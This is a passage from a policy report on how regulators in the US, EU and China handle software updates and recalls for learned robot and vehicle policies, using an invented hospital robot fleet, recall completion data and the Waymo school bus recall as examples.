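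A plan may not take a device beyond its intended use. The FDA also wants the plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a promise to "keep improving the policy with data from the fleet" would be too vague. A change to the plan itself generally needs a new application. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still requires one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A separate draft from August 2024 extends these plans to devices without AI (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*).

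Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was one of the first devices with a plan for future modifications, and the FDA later singled it out for that plan. The software guides a nurse in moving an ultrasound probe across a patient's chest to get a usable picture of the heart. It is only a partial precedent for robots, because the nurse holds the probe and can ignore bad advice. If a learned policy moves a robot's arm, a person may not have time to correct a wrong movement.

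The FDA would probably not regulate the tray-lifting robot, because carrying meals is not a medical purpose. If the maker claimed the robot helps paralysed patients to eat, the robot could become a medical device. Suppose the FDA had already authorised it for handing objects to such patients, with a plan that listed improvements in grasping cups and cutlery but not trays. The maker would then need a new application for release 45. If the plan instead listed trays, as in the table, the maker could release the new weights to revisions B and C as soon as the weights passed the tests, but not to revision A.

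### Audits, filings and self-certification for cars

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), authorities check how a carmaker manages its updates and leave most individual updates to the company. UNECE is the United Nations commission whose vehicle rules apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024.

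A carmaker needs type approval for each model, which is an authority's confirmation that the model meets the rules. It also needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system, a set of procedures that an authority or its technical service audits. For each update, the maker has to identify the cars that can use it, check that the update is safe, and determine whether it affects an approved system such as the steering. If the update changes nothing that the approval covers, the maker records its assessment and sends the update. Otherwise, the maker has to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one.

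A software identification number, the RXSWIN, links the approval to the software in the car. In an example from UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*, the number for steering, which UN Regulation 79 covers, begins with "RX79", followed by the maker's code for that version of the steering software. The maker keeps a register of the software each number covers, including data such as hashes for detecting alterations. An inspector can read the number from the car and look up what should be installed. According to a presentation by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis, the aim is to ensure that the software "is and stays compliant with vehicle type approval".

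Such a register would work well for learned policies, because the maker can hash the weights as easily as any other file. However, the number tracks only software that affects something a regulation covers. Under the same system, a robot maker could send release 45 after its own assessment if no regulation specified how an arm should move above a patient.

Officials are still revising the system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), a new series of amendments may require makers to change their management systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists questions that a Japanese test laboratory submitted in March 2026 about the identification number under the new series.

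The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that ISO 24089, a 2023 standard, is the closest match to the regulation. The standard describes how a company should organise its updates, from servers and software packaging to each delivery campaign. A robot maker could adopt most of it, since few of these steps are specific to cars. But following the standard does not give a company permission to sell its products.

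China's requirements for car updates depend on what the update changes. Since April 2022, carmakers have had to file their updates with the industry ministry. Filing is enough unless the update affects safety, emissions, energy use or theft protection, in which case they must also submit test evidence. An update that adds automated driving of Level 3 or higher, in which the car drives itself at least some of the time, needs the ministry's approval. The ministry and the market regulator tightened supervision in February 2025 and barred carmakers from using updates to hide defects. A mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new models since January 2026 and resembles UN Regulation 156.

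These Chinese rules do not cover hospital robots. If a regulator applied the same grading to them, release 45 would need at least test evidence, because it affects safety. It might also need approval, because it lets the robot do something new near people. A release that only made the robot better at gripping boxes could go out after filing. This grading has an advantage over a single threshold, because the regulator can concentrate on the few updates that add a dangerous ability.

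In the United States, no federal agency approves a car model before sale. The maker certifies that its cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA tests some of them later. Those standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, not how well an automated car drives. The maker can replace a driving policy without asking NHTSA, but it may not knowingly disable equipment that a standard requires, and it must report and remedy safety defects. States can be stricter. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars and decides where they may operate.

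Self-certification speeds up both good and bad updates. Tesla could send out its faulty release of October 2021 without federal approval, and it could start sending the correction less than two days later. The maker of the hospital robots has similar freedom in the United States if the robots are not medical devices. It could send release 45 after finishing its own tests, although it might have to pay damages if the robot scalded a patient.

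### European machinery rules from January 2027

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It covers warehouse and hospital robots but not cars. Industry representatives asked to delay its provisions on AI by at least 24 months, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026 did not change the starting date.

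Makers can assess most robots themselves. An independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must take part if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The invented robots' scanner and brakes work without machine learning, so the maker can assess the whole robot itself. If the maker replaced the scanner with a camera network that kept learning, a notified body would have to assess that network.

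The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes a network whose weights stay fixed between releases. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, includes a guidance sheet on these categories. The official guide to the whole regulation was still in preparation in April, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026).

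For machines already in service, the central term is substantial modification. The old directive gave little guidance on it, according to Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. Under the new regulation, a physical or digital change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
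- The danger calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on a manufacturer's legal duties and must reassess the machine. If a hospital fine-tuned the robots to lift trays and the change met these conditions, the hospital would count as the manufacturer of the modified robots.

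If the invented fleet's maker trains the new policy, release 45 clearly creates a new hazard. Whether it is a substantial modification depends partly on the protection the maker needs to add. The floor scanner cannot detect a patient's arm on the bed. If the robot needs a new sensor above the bed, and the maker has to change the safety controller to use it, the last condition is met. If an existing limit on the arm's force is enough, the same weights need no new assessment under this definition.

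The definition works well for a faster motor or a heavier gripper, which usually need new protection, but it can fail to cover a dangerous change in a policy. If new weights make the robot tip trays more often, the obvious remedy is to retrain the policy, which is neither a guard nor a measure for stability or strength. A maker that underestimates the danger may also decide that the robot needs no extra sensor, and so skip the assessment that could have revealed the mistake.

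The maker might argue that it had planned from the start to teach the robots new tasks. In that case, its original risk assessment should have covered the trays, including hot liquids and people in bed. A general statement that the robot will learn new skills would support this argument only weakly, because nobody can assess the hazards of a task the maker has not named.

Even if release 45 is not a substantial modification, the maker still has legal duties. The European Union requires a machine to identify its safety-relevant software at any time and to record changes to its software. The log of safety software versions has to cover five years after each upload, less than half of the invented fleet's 12 years. A machine with self-evolving behaviour may not act outside its "defined task and movement space". If this rule applies and the maker defined the task as carrying boxes, the maker has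 to revise that definition and the risk assessment before the robot handles trays.

### The AI Act after the digital omnibus

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on changes that fits learned policies better, but it no longer applies directly to most robots. High-risk AI systems must pass an assessment before sale and another after a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification by what the system does rather than by the protection it needs. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project.

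The European Commission's *Article 43* also has a special rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not require another one. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as the system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions. The robots in the invented fleet do not learn this way, because their weights stay the same until the maker sends a release. Their maker would have to rely on the general exemption for foreseen changes.

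The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, is a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a list of products, already including cars, that the AI Act leaves largely to the rules of their own industries. The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes that regulation as the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

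| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists the provisions that the Commission must carry over into the new machinery rules. They include risk management, human oversight, quality management and monitoring after sale, but not Article 43. The article on quality management mentions procedures for handling modifications, so the new rules may include something similar. Until the Commission adopts those rules, a robot maker cannot assume that the AI Act's treatment of foreseen changes will protect it.

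A robot that counts as a medical device in Europe would still come under the AI Act if it is high-risk. If release 45 extended its intended purpose to lifting trays, and the first assessment had not provided for this, the maker would need a new assessment. However, if a robot model is already on sale when the rules begin, the Act will cover it only after a significant change to its design. A medical robot first sold in July 2028 could therefore receive many releases before the Act applied to it. The omnibus does not specify whether new weights with the same network design would be a significant change. This omission is awkward for products that change mainly through their weights.

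### How tightly a plan can bound retraining

The best argument for approving changes in advance is that good fixes reach robots sooner. Under an approved plan, the maker of the invented fleet could start the staged rollout on the day a release passed its tests, instead of waiting 90 days. Pass marks agreed beforehand also stop a maker under commercial pressure from explaining away a bad result. Because the regulator has already seen the test methods, it can spend its time on changes outside the plan.

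These benefits depend on knowing which behaviour a change can affect. Zhu and colleagues found that training on a new task can destroy earlier skills. If the maker retrained the whole policy for release 45, a plan that describes the release as "lifting trays" would be incomplete. The plan would also need 60 comparisons to rule out serious regressions, one for each of the fleet's 20 existing kinds of task on each of the three hardware revisions.

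As calculated earlier, ruling out a drop of one percentage point in a single comparison takes about 4,750 trials of each policy. With that many trials, a new policy that is exactly as good as the old one has an 80 percent chance of passing. If the 60 results are independent, its chance of passing every comparison is 0.8⁶⁰, or less than one in 500,000. To raise its chance of passing all 60 to 90 percent, the maker needs about 16,000 trials of each policy per comparison, or 1.9 million trials in total. Those trials take 256,000 robot hours, a sixth of all the work the fleet does in eight weeks.

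Allowing a drop of three points instead of one would reduce the work to a ninth. But each release could then be nearly three points worse than the last and still pass, so performance on a task could fall by almost 18 points over six releases, in less than a year. The plan should therefore require comparing each release with the version the regulator originally examined, as well as with the previous release.

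Even a change that stays within its approved plan can cause problems in other systems. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses the score to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. Both may now receive scores outside the range their makers tested, although neither system has changed. Similarly, release 45 might place trays closer to the edge of the table, where another company's robot cannot pick them up safely. The plan for the first robot would need to include a test with the second.

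CERRE also points out that a maker can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition means fewer applications later, so makers have a reason to include every change they can imagine. It is doubtful that existing procedures can assess such broad claims. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, question whether several product-testing procedures suit AI systems. A reasonable rule would be to approve a change in advance only if the maker can name the tests that would show it had gone too far.

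For the trays, the maker could meet that rule by training a separate module and leaving the shared weights alone. The 60 comparisons would then be largely unnecessary, though the maker would still have to test the trays and the choice of module on each revision. The plan could also name the events that would trigger a rollback, and limit the arm's speed and force above a bed with safety functions that no release can change. These limits would hold even if the new module behaved in a way the tests had missed.

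Retraining the shared network should need separate approval, at least until makers can predict its side effects much better. If the maker retrains once a year, as suggested earlier, the regulator would review about 12 retrained networks over the fleet's life instead of 78 releases. The maker could prepare for a 90-day review each year. The plan would need to allow the maker to restrict the robots on the same day it discovers a dangerous fault between reviews.

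## How recalls work and how many machines they reach

If a dangerous policy gets past the maker's tests and any approval, the maker may have to recall the robots. A recall is a formal, legally recorded campaign to correct or remove a product with a safety defect. The remedy can be a repair, new software or a restriction on use. American car recalls reach about two thirds of the vehicles on average, but Tesla's remote updates have reached more than 96 percent, so recalls of connected robots should reach a much larger share than most car recalls do. However, no American agency clearly has the power to order a recall of warehouse robots, and recall rules are mostly written for products with a faulty part, which a learned policy does not have.

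### A car recall step by step

A car recall begins when the maker or NHTSA decides that vehicles have a safety defect or don't meet a federal safety standard. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), the agency influenced 123 of the 997 recalls in 2025, but those 123 covered just over half of the 31.3 million vehicles and other items recalled.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) sets out what the maker must tell the agency, and NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) describes the steps that follow:

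1. Within five working days of deciding that a defect affects safety, the maker files a Part 573 report, which takes its name from that part of the federal rules. The first version has to identify the maker, the vehicles, the defect and its risk.
2. The maker adds the other details as it confirms them. These include the number of vehicles, the percentage that probably have the defect, the complaints and field reports that led to the decision, and the planned remedy.
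3. Within 60 days of the report, the maker writes to the owners by first-class mail. If the remedy isn't ready, it sends an interim letter and writes again later.
4. The maker repairs or replaces the car or refunds its price, without charge. This duty lapses for cars first sold more than 15 years before the notice.
5. The maker reports its progress every quarter for two years, then once a year for three years.

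US federal law bans the sale of new cars with an open recall, and rental companies may not rent out such cars, but private owners may keep driving them, according to *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. Germany is stricter and withdraws the registration of cars whose owners ignore a recall.

The reporting rule covers vehicles that have left the maker's "direct control". This wording fits privately owned cars better than a driverless-taxi fleet operated by its developer, although Waymo does file recalls for the cars it operates.

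### Corrections and removals of medical devices

The FDA recognizes two kinds of medical device recall. In a correction, the maker repairs, adjusts, relabels or inspects the device where it is. In a removal, the maker moves the device elsewhere to do this work. Installing new software on an infusion pump in a hospital ward is a correction.

If a maker corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, it must report this to the FDA within ten working days of starting. If the maker decides that no report is necessary, it must keep a record of its reasons. The FDA assigns each recall to a class according to the danger. The examples in the table are for an imaginary robot that feeds patients.

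| Class | Possible harm | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | A reasonable chance of serious injury or death | The arm pushes a spoon into a patient's throat |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | The arm sometimes spills warm soup |
| III | Harm is unlikely | The label gives the wrong battery type |

During the recall, the maker contacts some or all of its customers to check that they received the notice and acted on it. The FDA can also make its own checks. It closes the recall only when it finds that the maker has made all reasonable efforts and that it is reasonable to assume the devices have been corrected or removed.

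Car recalls have no such closing decision and never expire, so an owner can still ask for the repair after the maker's last report. NHTSA acknowledges that it cannot verify the number of repairs makers report. The medical procedure is the better model for closing robot recalls, because an outside body has to judge whether the recall has worked.

### How NHTSA calculates a completion rate

NHTSA measures the progress of a recall with a completion rate:

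*C* = *R* / (*N* − *X*)

Here *N* is the number of vehicles in the recall, and *X* is the number that the maker reports as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable. *R* is the number remedied, including vehicles that passed inspection without needing a repair and those returned to the maker's stock. If the maker of the invented fleet recalls all 2,500 revision B robots, repairs 1,760 and reports 300 as scrapped, the completion rate is 1,760 / 2,200, or 80 percent. If the scrapped robots were not subtracted, the rate would be about 70 percent.

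NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports an average completion rate of 65.8 percent for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. This average gives large recalls more weight and includes only recalls with at least five quarterly reports. For 2024 recalls, NHTSA reports an average of 73.4 percent.

Such averages depend heavily on how they are calculated. In NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2018), General Motors' recalls from 2014 have a completion rate of 56 percent if every vehicle counts equally and 78 percent if every recall does, because a few very large recalls had low completion rates. The rate also depends on when it is measured. When the agency used each recall's fifth report instead of its latest, the overall rate for the same recalls fell from 67 to 60 percent.

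### Remote and workshop recalls compared

Two Tesla recalls show how much the type of remedy can matter. Recall 23V-838 covered 2,031,220 cars whose controls did too little to prevent drivers from misusing Autopilot. Tesla sent new software over the network, though NHTSA later questioned whether it was an adequate remedy. Recall 24V-967 covered 487 cars with an airbag that could tear as it inflated. Only a workshop could fix the airbag. The percentages below come from the counts in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) and *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026).

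| Quarterly report | Software, 23V-838 | Airbag, 24V-967 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 89.7% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 94.4% | 45.4% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 65.7% |
| 6 | 98.6% | 74.9% |
| 8 | 98.8% | |

The first row slightly favours the software recall because Tesla began sending the update weeks before it wrote to the owners. By the sixth report, that early start makes little difference, and the gap is still 24 percentage points.

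Even when a recall remedy is delivered remotely, the last few cars take a long time to reach. At the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars had the new software and 23,728 did not. Only 1,858 cars had received it in the final quarter, and at that pace the rest would take more than three years. Some of them are probably off the road for good. Tesla reported no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is implausible for two million cars over two years.

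Other Tesla recalls show the same gap. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* includes twelve that reached their eighth quarterly report in 2025. The five that Tesla remedied with remote updates had completion rates between 96.5 and 99.7 percent, and the other seven had rates between 69.4 and 88.7 percent. The type of remedy probably explains much of the difference, since all twelve recalls came from one maker and the two ranges don't overlap. However, NHTSA advises against comparing recalls because parts shortages delay some, and the remote recalls were also much larger.

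Most recalled vehicles still need a workshop visit. According to NHTSA, recalls with at least a partly remote remedy covered 4.4 million of the 29.3 million vehicles recalled in 2025, or 15 percent, down from 6.8 million of 29.4 million, or 23 percent, in 2024. These figures count all vehicles in those recalls, whether or not they received the update, and some vehicles in a partly remote recall may still need a visit.

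Suppose a defect in all 5,000 robots of the invented fleet seriously injures someone once per 100,000 hours. If the recall stalls at 75 percent, the remaining 1,250 robots work 2.5 million hours a year and cause 25 serious injuries. At 98.8 percent, about 60 robots remain and cause 1.2 serious injuries a year, which is still more than the target allows for the entire fleet, so the maker has to stop the robots it has not yet repaired. A carmaker can usually only advise owners not to drive, but a robot maker can build in a rule that prevents a robot with an open recall from starting work.

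### Why recalls miss machines

Many owners never learn of a recall. Makers buy owners' addresses from vehicle registration records, but in older campaigns up to 30 percent of the unrepaired cars change owner or address each year. According to NHTSA, one carmaker found that about 45 percent of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its letters. Other owners know about the recall but do not get the repair. In a 2018 survey, 40 percent of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason.

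Recall completion rates are lower when cars are older or the remedy is delayed. For recalls between 2018 and 2022, NHTSA found an average completion rate of 84 percent when all the cars were at most three years old, well above the rates for recalls that included older cars. Newer cars still go to the maker's dealers for servicing, where staff can do the recall work at the same visit. The rate was about 80 percent when owners heard of an available remedy within 60 days of the Part 573 report, but about 50 percent when they had to wait more than a year. Large recalls are more likely to involve a wait. From 2021 to 2025, makers had a final remedy within two months for 79 percent of recalls, but these covered only 53 percent of the recalled vehicles.

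Persistent outreach can make up for some of this. Takata's airbag inflators, which could explode and throw metal fragments into the car, led to the largest recall in American history. Many of the cars were old and parts were scarce, but the carmakers eventually reached almost 80 percent, according to GAO, by contacting owners at least monthly through several channels and offering loan cars, towing and repairs at home.

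Robots in warehouses and hospitals should be easier to find than old cars. The hypothetical fleet works in hundreds of buildings, each with a manager the maker can call, and most of the robots report their software version over the network. A technician from the maker could also work on several robots in one visit.

Household robots are more like products that owners do not register than like vehicles. For recalls that began in 2023, the average completion rate was 67.0 percent for vehicles, but between 12 and 27 percent for tyres, child seats and other equipment. NHTSA attributes the difference mainly to vehicle registration, which makes owners easier to trace. A network connection can partly replace registration, but not if a robot's second owner has never connected it. Makers of household robots should therefore ask for the owner's contact details during set-up and after every reset.

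### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The best data so far on recalls of products that contain learned models come from medicine. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had cleared. They counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event.

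Sixty devices, or 6.3 percent, had at least one recall, and together they had 182 events. Of these, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 involved a delay or loss of function. The share of devices with a first recall was 3.4 percent within a year of clearance and 8.2 percent within five years. In the first year, 43.4 percent of the events happened, about double the share for all devices cleared by the same route, 510(k), which does not require the maker to test the device on patients beforehand.

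Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a separate study of 903 AI-enabled devices, also linked missing information about clinical studies to recalls. Neither study shows that better testing would have prevented the recalls, since makers that publish no studies may differ in other ways.

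It can take years for the FDA to close a recall. At the end of the first study, 108 of the 182 events (59.3 percent) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Some of the other unresolved events had begun only recently, so the figure does not mean that 59 percent of such recalls fail.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public reports of validation, had little follow-up time for devices cleared after 2022, and left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls. The last gap is the most serious for robot fleets, because a maker may correct a learned model in a routine update that never appears in the recall database. A few devices with many recalls also strongly affect the event counts, and the categories do not separate faults in a learned model from faults in the surrounding machine. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department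 said it could not confirm the numbers.

### A surgical robot and a breathing machine

In 2021, Zimmer Biomet recalled version 3.1 of the software for ROSA One Brain, a robot arm that helps surgeons position instruments in brain operations. A software fault could leave the arm in the wrong position, and the FDA put the recall in Class I. The version number was enough to identify the affected robots, as it would be for a faulty policy. Confirming a fix is harder for a policy, because engineers have to run repeated trials to show that the dangerous movement has become rare enough.

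The recall of Philips breathing machines shows that a remedy can introduce new faults. In June 2021, Philips began recalling millions of ventilators and machines for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The foam that dampened the machines' noise could break down, and patients might inhale particles or gases from it. In March 2022, the FDA ordered Philips to improve its notices because many patients apparently still did not know about the recall.

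Philips replaced the foam with a different material. In some repaired ventilators, the new foam could come loose and block the flow of air. Some repaired ventilators also still contained particles of the old foam. The company also recalled more than 1,000 repaired sleep apnoea machines because it had given them wrong or duplicate serial numbers. A machine with another machine's number could run on the wrong patient's settings.

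The serial number mistake could easily happen in a robot fleet. If a workshop replaces the computer of a revision A robot and registers the robot as revision B, the maker's server will send it a policy untested on its older camera. The robot would still count as remedied in the completion rate. After every recall repair, the technician should compare the hardware the robot reports with the parts installed in it.

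### Who can order a robot recall

Most recalls are voluntary, but makers have a stronger reason to act if an authority can force them to. Whether an authority has that power depends on what the robot is for and where it works.

| Robot | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless car | NHTSA | National vehicle authorities and the European Commission |
| Medical robot | FDA | National medical device authorities |
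| Household robot | Consumer Product Safety Commission | National market surveillance authorities |
| Factory or warehouse robot | No agency with a clear general power | National market surveillance authorities |
| Humanoid in a shop or amusement park | Unclear | National market surveillance authorities |

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers products for use in homes, schools and recreation. A maker must notify the agency within 24 hours of obtaining information pointing to a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The CPSC can order a repair, replacement or refund after a hearing, though it usually negotiates a recall instead.

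The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has no power over products that consumers do not normally buy or use, including most factory and warehouse robots. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, can fine an employer for exposing staff to a dangerous robot, and can ask a court to stop work when the danger is imminent. It cannot order the robot's maker to repair the same model in other companies' buildings. The FDA can act on dangerous radiation from a robot's laser scanner, but not on injuries caused by its arm striking someone.

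Suppose a fault in the shared policy causes one of the hypothetical robots to crush a worker's hand in an Ohio warehouse. OSHA could investigate that warehouse, but no federal agency has clear authority to order the maker to warn the hundreds of other sites or withdraw the release. The maker would have good reasons to act anyway, because injured workers could sue and customers could cancel their contracts, but the lawsuits and cancellations may come too late. Until Congress closes this gap, customers can write recall duties into their purchase contracts, including a deadline for notices and a right to know how many of the affected robots have been fixed.

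A humanoid that a shop rents to entertain visitors falls between these categories. The CPSC might argue that the public uses or enjoys the robot, while the maker might answer that it sells only to businesses. The gap has some practical importance because many of the humanoids now in service work in such places.

In the European Union, recall powers cover both consumer products and machines used at work. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can require a maker to correct, withdraw or recall a product that presents a serious risk. They can also demand access to embedded software if they need it to check whether a product follows the rules. With access to a policy's weights, they could test the exact release that caused an accident, although the weights alone would not show why the robot failed.

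European law defines a recall as bringing a product back from its users, so a remote update is a corrective measure rather than a recall, though it can serve the same purpose. A maker that recalls a household robot generally has to let the buyer choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

### When a learned policy counts as defective

The questions in a Part 573 report suit a faulty part. The next table compares plausible answers for a batch of cracked brake hoses with those for a policy that sometimes fails to detect crouching people.

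| Question | Brake hoses | Learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which units might have the defect? | Cars built in March | All robots that have run releases 40 to 44 |
| How do they differ from the rest? | Hoses from one supplier | Only in their software |
| What percentage have it? | 2% | 100%, though most will never injure anyone |
| Where is it? | In the left front hose | In no single place among the weights |

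The percentage of robots with a defect can be misleading. If the 5,000 robots each run 2,000 hours a year, and 1 percent have a broken part that causes an incident every 1,000 hours, the fleet has 100 incidents a year. It also has 100 a year if all the robots share a policy that causes an incident every 100,000 hours. In the first case, technicians can inspect the robots, repair 50 and clear the other 4,950. In the second, inspection can't clear any robot because they all have the faulty policy, so the remedy has to reach all 5,000.

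Every learned policy fails sometimes, so someone has to decide what failure rate counts as a defect. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a US federal appeals court ruled that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation. What number is significant depends partly on how severe the failures are. This test suits learned policies well because it does not require anyone to find a broken part or explain the cause.

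Injury counts alone would still be a poor way to apply it. In a fleet that exactly meets its safety target, any one release has a 1.1 percent chance of two or more serious injuries, but the chance that at least one of 78 releases reaches that count is 57 percent. Declaring a policy defective after two serious injuries would therefore probably mislabel at least one acceptable release during the fleet's life. Requiring three would reduce that chance to about 4 percent, but a third person would have to be hurt before the maker acted.

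A better test is to reproduce the behaviour. After the first injury, engineers can place a crouching dummy in the same aisle and repeat the approach 100 times. Suppose the safety case allows the robot to miss the dummy once in 1,000 approaches, and it misses five times in 100. If the true rate were within the limit, the chance of five or more misses would be less than one in 10 million. The maker can then describe the defect by the release, the hardware revision, the situation and the measured miss rate. A regulator can use these details to test the robots after the remedy.

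The limit should apply to a specific behaviour, because a fleet with a good average safety record can still do one thing dangerously. Waymo's freeway recall went ahead even though it involved no collisions and the company's fleet injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. If the limit applied only to the average, a maker could leave a correctable hazard in place by arguing that its robots are safer overall than the workers they replaced.

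Wear further complicates the definition because the 1975 ruling excludes failures caused by normal ageing and wear. Suppose that robots running release 41 collide with shelves whenever the camera has slipped by two degrees, while release 40 tolerated a slip of five. The maker could blame the camera mount, and the customer could blame the new policy. It would be fair to call this a defect in the release if the maintenance manual still permits a slip of two degrees, since the customer has kept the robot in the condition the maker asked for.

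The line between a routine improvement and a recall is also unclear. Each of the invented fleet's 78 releases will probably make some unsafe movement rarer. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall when it sent out an update that helped cars detect the lights of emergency vehicles. The agency held that a maker must file a recall whenever an update corrects a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, even if the cars already have the new software. Without these filings, the public record would omit many of the defects that makers repair fastest.

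The five-day deadline starts when the maker decides that a safety defect exists, which gives a hesitant maker a reason to keep collecting data. A laboratory report usually settles whether a broken part is defective, but a failure rate can always be measured more precisely. The maker of the invented fleet could set limits for the fleet's most dangerous behaviours before each release and treat a confirmed breach as the decision that starts the five days.

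## Checking whether a software remedy worked

A recall can reach every machine without removing the danger. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars in its school bus recall before it filed the recall report, yet some of its cars continued to pass stopped school buses. NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether a recall's scope or remedy was adequate. Incident counts can show within weeks whether a remedy has had any effect, but they take months to show that it has removed nearly all of the danger. The counts can also mislead, especially if the incidents have several causes or a restriction has kept the machines away from the hazard.

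### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why its cars sometimes drove on too early. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking school buses, public buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car moved off while the signals were still on.

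Testing the new prediction method on its own might not have revealed this regression, because the danger came from the way an older rule used the method's results. The method may even have predicted traffic better on average.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-September | Waymo sends the August release to most of its cars |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 miles per hour and then passes a bus |
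| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions. School districts counted more incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the Austin district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend its service near schools, but the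 company declined, saying its fixes were sufficient.

### Which causes the update addressed

The hotfix gave waiting for a school bus priority over keeping out of its way. It also included other improvements related to school buses, which Waymo's report does not specify.

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, one of its cars passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

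In this case the car waited until a remote worker gave it wrong information, so the new order of priorities could not have helped. Waymo could have a second worker confirm such information, or have the car keep waiting while its cameras still detect flashing lights. Less than six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked the company, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), about the role of remote staff at school buses.

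The incident that led to the first federal investigation may have had yet another cause. In Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. Waymo said at the time that the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign from its position.

| Cause | Example | Did the November update address it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
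| A rule against blocking buses overrode the duty to wait | 22 September 2025 | Yes |
| The bus's signals were out of the car's sight | Atlanta, September 2025 | Unclear |
| Remote staff gave a wrong answer | Austin, 12 January 2026 | Not by changing the priorities |

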